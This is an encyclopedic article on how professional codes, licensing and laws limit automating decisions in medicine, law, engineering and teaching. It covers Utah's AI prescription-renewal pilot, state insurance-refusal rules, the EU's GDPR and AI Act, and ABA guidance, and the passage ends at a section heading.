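# Professional ethics and codified duties as limits on automating decisions in medicine, law, education and engineering

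## Professional bodies, their codes and the ways they reserve a decision

Professional ethics is the set of duties that people take on when they enter an occupation such as medicine, law, teaching or engineering, on top of the duties everyone has. Professional associations put most of these duties in codes. Licensing boards and courts enforce some of them, and employers and unions copy others into contracts. Many of the duties restrict who may make a decision. For example, only a doctor or another qualified prescriber may order a drug, and only a licensed engineer may approve the drawings for a public bridge. The people who wrote such rules mostly had quacks and untrained assistants in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the same work, so the rules also limit what a hospital, law firm, school or engineering company may automate.

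There is no settled definition of a profession, but most definitions begin with knowledge. Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, describes professionals as people who know things that their clients lack but need for important decisions. Because clients cannot check the advice, legislators and courts regulate the adviser. They require a licence beforehand, impose duties of loyalty and care during the work, and hold the adviser liable for bad advice afterwards. The American judge Richard Posner, whom Haupt cites, takes the more sceptical view that it is enough for the public to believe a group has special knowledge. The example is medicine in medieval Italy, which had high prestige but little ability to heal. If a machine has the knowledge too, then on Haupt's account keeping a decision in human hands requires some reason besides expertise, such as loyalty or having somebody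 to hold to account. On Posner's account, professionals could keep the decision for as long as the public believes in their special knowledge, whether or not this still protects anyone.

A professional's duties also differ from ordinary morality. In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) give the examples of doctors, who may ask intrusive questions and act for their own patients at some cost to others, and lawyers, who take their client's side. These obligations come with the job, whatever the practitioner privately believes. Asscher and Musolesi consider most published principles for AI, such as beneficence and justice, too general to be much use for questions about such duties.

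The professional bodies that set or enforce such duties have very different powers. A professional association is a membership body that writes a code and lobbies. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons suspended the surgeon Donald Austin for six months over testimony he had given against a colleague. Austin sued and lost, but the suspension did not affect his medical licence. A licensing board, by contrast, controls the legal right to practise. When a panel of Britain's General Medical Council struck Andrew Wakefield off the register in 2010, over research that had linked a childhood vaccine to autism, he could no longer work as a doctor in the country.

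Courts regulate American lawyers. New York's Appellate Division, for example, disbarred Rudy Giuliani in 2024 for false statements about the 2020 election. Judges hold this power largely in their own right, so lawyers depend less than other professions on a legislature for their rules. A union, by contrast, has no say over anyone's licence, and its main power is over the employer. It can still fine or expel a member who works through a strike. The United Auto Workers fined members $20 to $100 for doing so at the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, and the US Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1967.

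### How a sentence in a code becomes binding

By itself, a professional association's code binds only its members, and the harshest penalty for breaking it is expulsion. The code gains force when a body with more power adopts it.

A professional code often gets its legal force from the licensing authority. The American Bar Association, a voluntary body, publishes Model Rules that bind no lawyer until a state's highest court adopts them. Under one of the official comments to the Rules, lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology", and Haupt reports that several states have adopted measures to that end. Critics complain that these measures don't specify what competence with AI consists of. In Ohio, a statute lets the state medical board discipline a doctor directly for violating the code of the American Medical Association, a private body.

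Negligence law works more slowly. A patient or client who comes to harm sues, and the court decides whether the professional fell below the standard of care, which in most cases means the custom of the profession. A code is evidence of that custom. Under the Model Rules, a breach does not by itself give the client a claim, but it may help to prove one. Some scholars object that relying on custom penalises the first professionals to adopt a new tool. Courts can also hold late adopters liable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case that Haupt cites, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most tugs of the time had none. Haupt asks what happens to the standard of care when AI becomes better at diagnosis than doctors, which in 2019 was mostly a thought experiment. If courts treat AI as they treated the radios, negligence law will push professionals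 to use it, and perhaps to defer to it, whatever their code says about independent judgement.

Contract is the remaining route. A hospital can make staff promise to follow a code, a union can bargain for the same promise from the employer, and membership of an association is itself a contract. McArdle and Benz (2025), in *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers*, compare how British bodies approach AI. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has a binding AI standard, in effect since 9 March 2026. Members and regulated firms must adopt governance policies, keep risk registers, document their checks on a tool before using it, and disclose its use to clients. The Solicitors Regulation Authority had issued only commentary by November 2025, consistent with its usual practice of setting outcomes and letting lawyers choose the method. McArdle and Benz write for insurers,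 who prefer the surveyors' approach because a detailed rule makes it easier to tell whether someone broke it. McArdle and Benz saw no sign that any of the bodies meant to restrict the use of AI. All of the bodies insisted that the professional remains accountable for the result, which is a weaker requirement than having the professional make the decision.

### Three ways to renew a prescription

A woman who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure asks for another three months' supply. If the law allows only a licensed prescriber to authorise the renewal, it is a reserved decision, meaning that only a qualified human may make it. The doctor can consult software, a colleague or a textbook, but must make the decision personally.

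In a supported decision, AI may gather information, draft or recommend, but a named professional decides. For a prescription renewal, the software might collect the patient's latest blood pressure and kidney results, flag an interaction with another drug and draft the renewal. The doctor then reads the draft and decides whether to approve it.

A decision is automated if it takes effect without a professional first approving that particular case. In a pilot, Utah has allowed software to check requests to renew prescriptions for some drugs and send the renewals straight to the pharmacy. Such renewals are automated even if a doctor audits a sample of them a month later, because no professional approved them before the patients got their drugs.

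A decision can be both reserved and supported, since a doctor who makes a reserved decision is free to use AI support. Reserving a decision in law makes it harder to automate. If doctors approve prescription renewals only by custom, a clinic's managers can switch to automatic renewal themselves, but they have to get the law changed first if it reserves that approval to doctors.

The border between supported and automated decisions is much less secure. Suppose the same doctor has sixty drafts on the screen at six in the evening and approves them all with one button. Formally, these count as sixty supported decisions, even if the doctor has not read the drafts. Most of the weaknesses in the instruments below involve this kind of approval.

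### The instruments of reservation

The plainest way to reserve a decision is to require a licence or title for it, and to grant these only to humans who have completed the training and passed the examinations. Haupt's analysis gives a reason for excluding machines. Professional discipline works by threat, and a surgeon who may lose a licence has reason to be careful, whereas a machine-learning system is unlikely to change its behaviour because it might be disciplined. Punishing the programmers becomes less effective as more of the system's behaviour comes from what it has learned. Restricting licences to humans at least ensures that there is someone whom the threat of discipline can influence.

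But the examination tests whether candidates can do the work, not whether they can supervise a machine that does it. Haupt notes that even a licensed professional is not qualified to oversee technology they do not understand. Many laws also protect only a title. In England it is illegal to pose as a solicitor, but anyone may call themselves a lawyer or an engineer and sell most kinds of legal advice.

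A ban on unauthorised practice goes further and makes it unlawful to do the work without a licence. It applies to a company that sells machine-generated legal or medical advice directly to the public. The ban's weakness is that practice is hard to define. A chatbot that answers a husband's questions about divorce one after another falls somewhere between a book on the subject, which is not legal practice, and a letter advising him, which is. Haupt notes that the line between talking about medicine and practising it is similarly blurred. American vendors also have a constitutional argument, because some scholars think free-speech protection could extend to what AI systems produce. Haupt would apply the rule that already governs human advisers, under which states may license them and the First Amendment is no defence to liability for bad advice.

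Haupt also suggests that a system that advises without supervision should itself need a licence in advance. In 2019, Haupt left this as a matter for later because AI seldom gave advice on its own. That premise is now outdated. Asscher and Musolesi describe lay people widely using AI for expert work such as legal and medical advice. They also note that some uses of AI, for example in translation, replace no professional because the user would never have hired one.

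The ban does not cover a licensed lawyer who forwards a machine's memo to the client unread, because that lawyer is authorised to practise. Duties not to delegate judgement are meant for this case. The American Bar Association's Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to exercise "independent professional judgment". Haupt expects it to clash with any practice in which AI performs part of the advising, and cites the legal writer Katherine Medianik's view that a lawyer who relies blindly on the technology may already be in breach. Because nobody can watch a judgement being formed, enforcers will tend to hear of a breach only after something has gone visibly wrong. Some reliance is also proper. Doctors accept figures from laboratory machines every day without repeating the test, and no one accuses them of delegating. The rule does not specify when relying on a tool becomes handing over the decision.

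Sign-off is a professional's recorded approval of a piece of work, and it makes that person answerable for it. Engineers have a strict version, called responsible charge, under which whoever seals a design must have directed and understood the work. In other fields, a signature may not show that the signer did either. Even a conscientious reviewer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. The signer also rarely controls the pace of the work. An employer who sets a quota of sixty approvals an hour gets the speed of automation, but the sign-off rule then adds hardly any checking and shifts liability for errors to the signer.

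Newer, one-way rules let a machine approve but not refuse. Since January 2025, California has allowed health insurers' software to approve a treatment, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one as medically unnecessary. Easy cases go through quickly, and a human has to answer for each refusal, where the patient stands to lose. But the rule makes sense only if a wrong approval does less harm than a wrong refusal, and often it does more. Wrongly refusing to renew the blood pressure tablets means a delay and a phone call in most cases, while wrongly renewing them could damage the patient's kidneys. Wrongly approving a bridge is also clearly more dangerous than wrongly rejecting it. For decisions like these, the rule would have to be reversed, so that the machine could refuse but only a human could approve. One-way rules also mean that a clinician who sees only the requests the software didn't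 approve knows the software's result before reviewing each one, which may influence the clinician's judgment.

### The general law in Europe

Two European Union (EU) laws apply across all four professions, regardless of licensing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a machine alone. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* lists three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The exceptions are wide. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, automation is lawful where a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law provides for it, or the person explicitly consents, but the person can still obtain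 human intervention.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation seems able to avoid it by putting an employee at the end of the process. The EU's highest court dealt with part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German agency SCHUFA calculated credit scores and banks made the loan decisions, so SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing, and a bank could say that a member of staff had looked at the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when lenders rely on it heavily. By the same logic, a school that admits pupils almost entirely on a vendor's score might bring the vendor under Article 22, though that goes beyond the facts of the case. Under the ruling, the test is how much weight the human gives to the machine's output, which is harder to prove than whether a human was involved.

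Article 22 is still in force, but the EU is considering changes to it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that included restructuring the article, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. By March 2026 the member states' compromise text appeared to have dropped the restructuring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In June, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) still included one loosening, which would let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would widen the contract exception considerably, since a human could take almost any such decision. The member states announced an agreed position in October, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating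 stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they still had to negotiate with the Parliament.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them, with the heaviest duties for systems on a high-risk list. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Article 14 obliges makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Apart from a two-person check on biometric identification, the article does not require a human to make or approve each decision. A school could therefore let software decide every exam mark while a member of staff oversees the process.

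None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as exam scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private school could therefore buy exam-marking software in 2027, leave it unchanged, and never come under the oversight duty. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, the competence Haupt found missing from the ordinary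 licence, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### How firmly each profession holds its decisions

Professional bodies' means of reserving a decision are strongest where everyone who does the work must hold a licence, and only medicine comes close to that. The table shows the usual position in the United States and Britain, though there are many local exceptions.

| Profession | Who needs a licence | What stays open to anyone | Main hold on decisions |
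|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Nearly everyone who diagnoses or prescribes | General health information | Licence and ban on unauthorised practice |
| Law | In the US, anyone who practises law; in England and Wales, those who carry out six reserved activities, such as conducting litigation | Legal information; in England and Wales, most legal advice | Ban on unauthorised practice; discipline by courts or regulators |
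| Engineering | In the US, engineers who offer services to the public; in Britain, hardly anyone | Most product and software engineering inside companies | Sign-off, where the law requires a seal |
| Teaching | Most teachers in state schools | Universities, tutoring, online courses, many private schools | Contract with the employer |

The range of legal work reserved for lawyers depends heavily on the country. A chatbot that drafts a demand letter for a tenant might break the law in an American state but be lawful in London.

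In engineering, the professional seal is a strong safeguard for work such as bridges, but its coverage is narrow. Most American states exempt manufacturers' engineers from licensing, so the people who design a car's braking software may hold no licence. In Britain a civil engineer can practise without joining any institution. McArdle and Benz found that neither the Institution of Civil Engineers nor the Institution of Structural Engineers had a formal AI standard by November 2025, and any standard written since would bind only their members.

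The teaching profession has even less power to reserve decisions for its members. A state can require qualified teachers in its own classrooms, but teaching algebra without a certificate is not an offence, and a company can sell an AI tutor to parents without anyone's permission. Inside the school, the certificate determines who may be hired to teach, but the employer usually decides whether the teacher or software sets a pupil's grade.

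## Diagnosis, prescribing and insurance refusals in medicine

A company that wants to automate a medical decision usually has to get a licensing rule changed or suspended first. Utah has suspended such rules for prescription renewals, while other American states have passed laws reserving particular decisions for clinicians. Medical associations disagree about how far AI should act alone.

### The associations and the British regulators

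The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on AI in October 2025. The statement allows AI to act independently in well-defined tasks, provided that humans remain accountable. In effect, the association accepts some automated decisions, since a person can be accountable for a system's results without approving each one. Agreeing on which tasks are well defined is difficult. Renewing a prescription for a tablet that the patient has taken for years seems an obvious example to a software company, but Utah's medical licensing board disagrees.

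The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the stricter position that AI cannot hold a licence as a physician. It has long preferred the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software assists a doctor. The AMA adopted policies on AI in June and November 2026, and that autumn it added frameworks on liability and on AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions.

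Since 2019, the AMA has wanted developers of autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat to accept liability for the systems' failures and to insure against it. It wants organisations to be liable if they force doctors to use a system whose risks the doctors cannot reduce. A vendor might avoid the developer's liability by keeping a doctor's approval in the process, because the system would then no longer count as autonomous, even if the doctor approved sixty drafts with one button.

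In Britain, the Professional Standards Authority, which published guidance on AI in April 2026, oversees the regulators of the health professions, including the General Medical Council. The council registers and disciplines doctors, and it holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. It has no similar power over a company whose software acts without a doctor, so its rule works when AI supports a doctor's decision but hardly applies when the decision is automated.

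### How Utah suspended its licensing rules

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it power to suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI. Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a video service with human doctors, applied to use software to renew prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The renewal service opened to patients in January 2026.

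The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised to take no action over unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic kept to the agreement, but the state did not license the software. The promise lasts twelve months and can be extended once by up to twelve more, though the office can end it at any time for any reason. Patients who are harmed can still sue the company.

The division similarly promised not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. Normally a doctor answers to the licensing authority for a prescription in their name. In the pilot, being named does not by itself put the doctor's licence at risk, so the doctor has less reason to check the AI's work.

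Utah can suspend only its own law, but federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that directly affects medical decisions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

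### How a renewal works

The patient pays $4, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about why they take the drug, whether it is working, what else they take, and any side effects, allergies or new illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, a Doctronic doctor takes over. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

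The list of about 190 drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software is not allowed to handle controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change a dose.

The agreement reduces doctors' review of the software's decisions over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The software therefore supports doctors' decisions in the first phase and automates them in the later phases, even though a doctor eventually reviews every case in the second. Late review still has some value for long-term drugs, because many of their harms develop over weeks, but it will not help a patient who reacts badly to the first dose.

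The monthly sample gives much weaker protection. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and made a dangerous error in one of every 500, it would make two such errors a month. Doctors checking a 5 per cent sample would review only 50 renewals, so they would find such an error about once every ten months.

Accounts of the phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if those are the classes meant, doctors would check more than 2,000 renewals in advance, far more than 250 patients in all. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 per cent sample, but the agreement requires a review of every case. That article appeared about seven months into the pilot, which was still in its first phase.

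### The licensing board's letter

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects, possible interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

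The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the board is advisory and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. Its main argument was that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. That answered the board's worry about safety in April, but not its objection to the later phases, when no doctor would approve a renewal in advance. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, said the state had in effect told members they had no say, though he was speaking only for himself. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

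In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) argued for the pilot in more detail, saying that the board was comparing the software with an ideal rather than actual practice. In many clinics a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent test results. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of most drugs without the prescriber's approval. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and without the software they may have to stop taking the drug. Estimates link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, though nobody yet knows how many of these deaths easier renewals would prevent.

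This is a good argument against holding software to a standard that clinics do not meet. But the office itself pointed out that the situations differ, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the software has only a questionnaire and a record of prescriptions. The office also acknowledged that a patient's full history matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. Kidney function, for example, may have declined since the last prescription without the patient noticing.

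The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record, or a free video appointment, for renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic be required to offer these and note why a patient declines. One reason it gave was that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood tests. In the same memo, the office proposed requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding screening questions and doctor's visits for blood thinners.

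Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the memo, the office also proposed to strike out the first two terms and lift the cap for renewals, because the company was in practice exercising clinical judgement.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) recounts that Jaiswal and colleagues criticised the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August. They still reported terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration. Either the company had not yet made the changes or the critics had read an older version. The company does carry malpractice insurance. Jaiswal and colleagues also observed that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", and they found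 no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes.

### The company's figures and the state's

Nearly all the numbers about the pilot come from Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the company's own doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The company's better-known figure of 97 per cent counts every renewal that either doctor found appropriate. The 91 per cent figure better indicates how often a single reviewer would have approved the renewal.

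When Doctronic's AI declined to renew a prescription, the company's doctors agreed 69 per cent of the time and thought it too cautious in the other cases. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients who are refused needlessly, but the agreement rates from the doctors' earlier review would no longer describe the adjusted system.

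On 22 October 2026 the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published fuller data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Of the renewals that doctors reviewed, they flagged 13 for safety, and in each of these both doctors disagreed with the AI. The earlier figure of 72 per cent probably leaves out requests that never reached a recommendation, for instance because the patient gave up or the drug was not on the list.

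Doctronic also reports no adverse events. Even if that is right, 600 renewals are too few to show that serious harm is rare. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no harm in 600 cases is still compatible with a true rate of one in 200. Doctors were also checking renewals before they went out, so a clean record reflects their checks as well as the software's performance.

The state has produced few figures of its own. In an update about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Officials had no robust evidence of benefits yet, and outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, added that reviewers agreed with the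 AI as often as with each other, but that finding too rests on the company's data. By November, ten volunteer clinicians were checking those data for the state.

### The newer pilots

Utah has approved more pilots without waiting for the results, and its slides mention about 40 new proposals for healthcare pilots. A second company, Legion, renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it serves only stable patients and may not diagnose or adjust a dose. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the state has also approved a twelve-month test of whether dental hygienists can use an AI tool to make certain diagnoses from X-rays without a dentist.

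Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state announced more pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators. The acne pilot goes beyond renewals because the AI issues a first prescription. A doctor must still review every case, as KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes, so for now these are supported decisions. Doctors also reviewed every case when Doctronic's renewals began. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) lists two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, among those that have signed on.

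### Whether software should hold a licence

A weakness of Utah's method is that Doctronic could prescribe after reaching an agreement with a state office, whereas a doctor must first train for years and pass examinations. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

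Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in May 2026 that autonomous clinical AI should need a licence. Haupt had raised a similar idea in 2019, while doubting that the threat of discipline would influence a machine. The proposal addresses a regulatory gap, since the FDA reviews devices before sale and states oversee the people who practise medicine, so a system that practises medicine may not be fully covered by either. Utah's slides include a version of the idea among several models to test. In this version, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would supervise it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could discipline it afterwards. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

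The AMA objects that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. Haupt's doubt that discipline would work on software supports this position, since software has no career to lose. Licensing boards also assume that a doctor who passes the examinations will cope tolerably with cases the examinations did not cover. Software may pass the same examinations and then fail on a case that any junior doctor would recognise. Its maker can also replace the model overnight, so a board would have to decide how large a change requires a new test.

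These objections are weaker against licensing the company. States already license hospitals and pharmacies, which also have no conscience or career but can lose their income. A regulator could also correct or withdraw every copy of a faulty system at once, whereas it can't correct a bad habit among thousands of doctors that way. But regulators may be unwilling to withdraw a system once many patients rely on it. The AMA's stated position rules out a physician's licence for AI, but a separate permit that made the developer liable would be reasonably consistent with its statements on liability since 2019.

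The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe a drug if the FDA had cleared the system and the state had authorised it for that drug. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* points out that such a law could displace state programmes like Utah's. It would at least settle whether a state alone can allow software to prescribe.

### Who may refuse insurance cover

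Health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, and refuse it if they consider the treatment medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120 lets software approve care but requires a clinician to make any decision to refuse, delay or change it on those grounds. The clinician must be competent in the medical issue and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The software's recommendations must also take account of the individual patient and may not rest solely on data about groups.

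An earlier case at the insurer Cigna shows why legislators wanted the law. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests and that patients had already had the treatment. A licensed clinician formally made each decision, so merely requiring sign-off would have changed nothing. California's requirement to consider the patient's history is better, but the law sets no minimum review time, and a regulator would need the insurer's records to prove that nobody read the file.

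Other states followed in 2025 with different wording, and the differences matter:

| State | Rule on refusals for medical reasons | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | An automated system may not make the refusal, "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Maryland | AI may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis of the refusal | January 2026 |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each refusal and use independent judgement | July 2026 |

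Nebraska's law is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can add a brief human review and say that AI was not the sole basis for a refusal. The EU's highest court addressed the same tactic in the SCHUFA case by asking how heavily the lender relied on the credit score. The Texas ban seems to cover software that is only partly responsible for a refusal, though it still permits automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

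Federal law largely shields health plans from these state laws when the employer pays workers' medical claims itself and hires an insurer only to handle the paperwork. Such plans cover most American workers who have insurance through a job. The state laws also cover only refusals on medical grounds, so software can generally still reject a claim because a form is missing or the policy excludes the treatment.

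Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older people, require a physician or another suitable professional to review a refusal on medical grounds. In January 2026 the government began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain procedures under traditional Medicare. Clinicians must make the refusals, but the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. Clinicians who work for these companies therefore have to protect their licences while their employers profit from refusals.

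### Therapy

Illinois restricts AI in therapy more than any of these laws restrict it in insurance. Since August 2025, it has barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for notes, scheduling and similar support, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect a client's emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

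Unlike most rules that reserve a decision for professionals, this one bans a tool even when a professional is willing to supervise it, presumably because in therapy the conversation is itself the treatment, and a therapist who reads the transcript later can't take back what the software said. The ban disadvantages people who cannot find or afford a therapist. The law exempts self-help materials, and it may not cover general chatbots that nobody markets as therapy, although people in distress talk to them every day.

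Other states have mostly regulated what companies claim. Nevada forbids companies from saying that their AI can provide mental health care, and California forbids AI systems from implying that they have a healthcare licence. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data. A company can comply with such laws by changing its advertising and warnings, whereas in Illinois it would have to withdraw the service or put a therapist in charge.

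### Where the line runs in late 2026

Doctors have never been the only people to triage patients, or sort them by urgency. On England's NHS 111 telephone line, call handlers without clinical training have for years followed software that directs callers to an ambulance, a doctor or home care. The limit is firmer in American hospitals, where anyone who comes to an emergency department asking for care is entitled to a screening examination by qualified medical staff. Triage does not count as that examination, so hospitals may lawfully use software to change a patient's place in the queue but not to send the patient home.

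American device law distinguishes roughly between software that supports a doctor's diagnosis and software that makes its own. Some software that advises a doctor is exempt from FDA review if the doctor can independently check the reasons for its advice. Software that reaches a finding by itself generally needs the agency's authorisation. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and produces a result without a specialist reading the image. In the trial behind that decision, it correctly identified about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of those without. It checks for only one disease, and patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist. The World Medical Association's statement leaves room for well-defined tasks like this, which is much narrower than deciding whether any of 190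 drugs still suits a patient.

| Decision | What AI may do | What stays with a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Rank patients and direct callers | The screening examination in American emergency departments |
| Diagnosis | Support most diagnoses; decide alone where a regulator has authorised the device | Most diagnoses |
| New prescription | Draft it; in Utah's acne pilot, issue it with a doctor's review | Approval of every case |
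| Renewal | Draft it; in Utah, issue it without prior review once a pilot passes its first phase | Approval elsewhere, apart from exceptions such as pharmacists' emergency refills |
| Refusal of insurance cover | Approve treatment and flag doubtful requests | Refusal on medical grounds, in Medicare Advantage and in states with laws like California's |

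## Legal advice, advocacy and judging

The law has different rules for advising a client, conducting a case in court, and deciding it. American states generally reserve legal advice for lawyers, while England mostly does not. In both countries people may conduct their own court cases, but anyone who does it for them must be an authorised lawyer. Judges decide cases unless both sides agree to use an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling binds them.

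### The duties of American lawyers

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies the Model Rules to generative AI. The opinion is only advice, but courts and state disciplinary authorities often look to it.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and cannot do, but it does not require them to check everything the tool produces. The committee gives the example of a tool that summarises contracts. A lawyer who has checked its summaries against a small batch of the contracts and found them accurate may not have to read the other contracts. In effect, the committee accepts checking by sample for some work, as Utah does for prescription renewals.

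Citations in court papers need a full check, even when lawyers use specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools hallucinated, or produced false material, 17 to 33 per cent of the time, although they looked up real documents before answering. The researchers tested tools from 2024, so current ones probably do better.

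The committee treats independent judgement as part of competence. Lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. For American lawyers, legal advice is therefore a reserved decision that AI may support, though the opinion sets no minimum amount of thought that the lawyer must give it.

Managers in a law firm must set a policy on AI, train their staff and supervise any help from outside the profession. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of its rule on supervising such help from non-lawyer "assistants" to "assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to software.

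Lawyers must also keep clients' information confidential. The committee requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters such information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. In 2026 an English immigration tribunal went further and held that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT amounts to publishing them on the internet.

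A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes prompting an AI tool may charge for that time and for the time spent checking the draft, but not for the hours the work would once have taken. The committee thought it may also be unreasonable to charge the usual flat fee for work that AI has made much quicker. Lawyers who bill by the hour are therefore paid to check AI's work, while under a flat fee every hour of checking reduces the firm's profit. Baker McKenzie, one of the world's largest law firms, is moving away from hourly billing as its default, and if other firms follow, lawyers will have less financial reason to check.

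### A brief with an invented case

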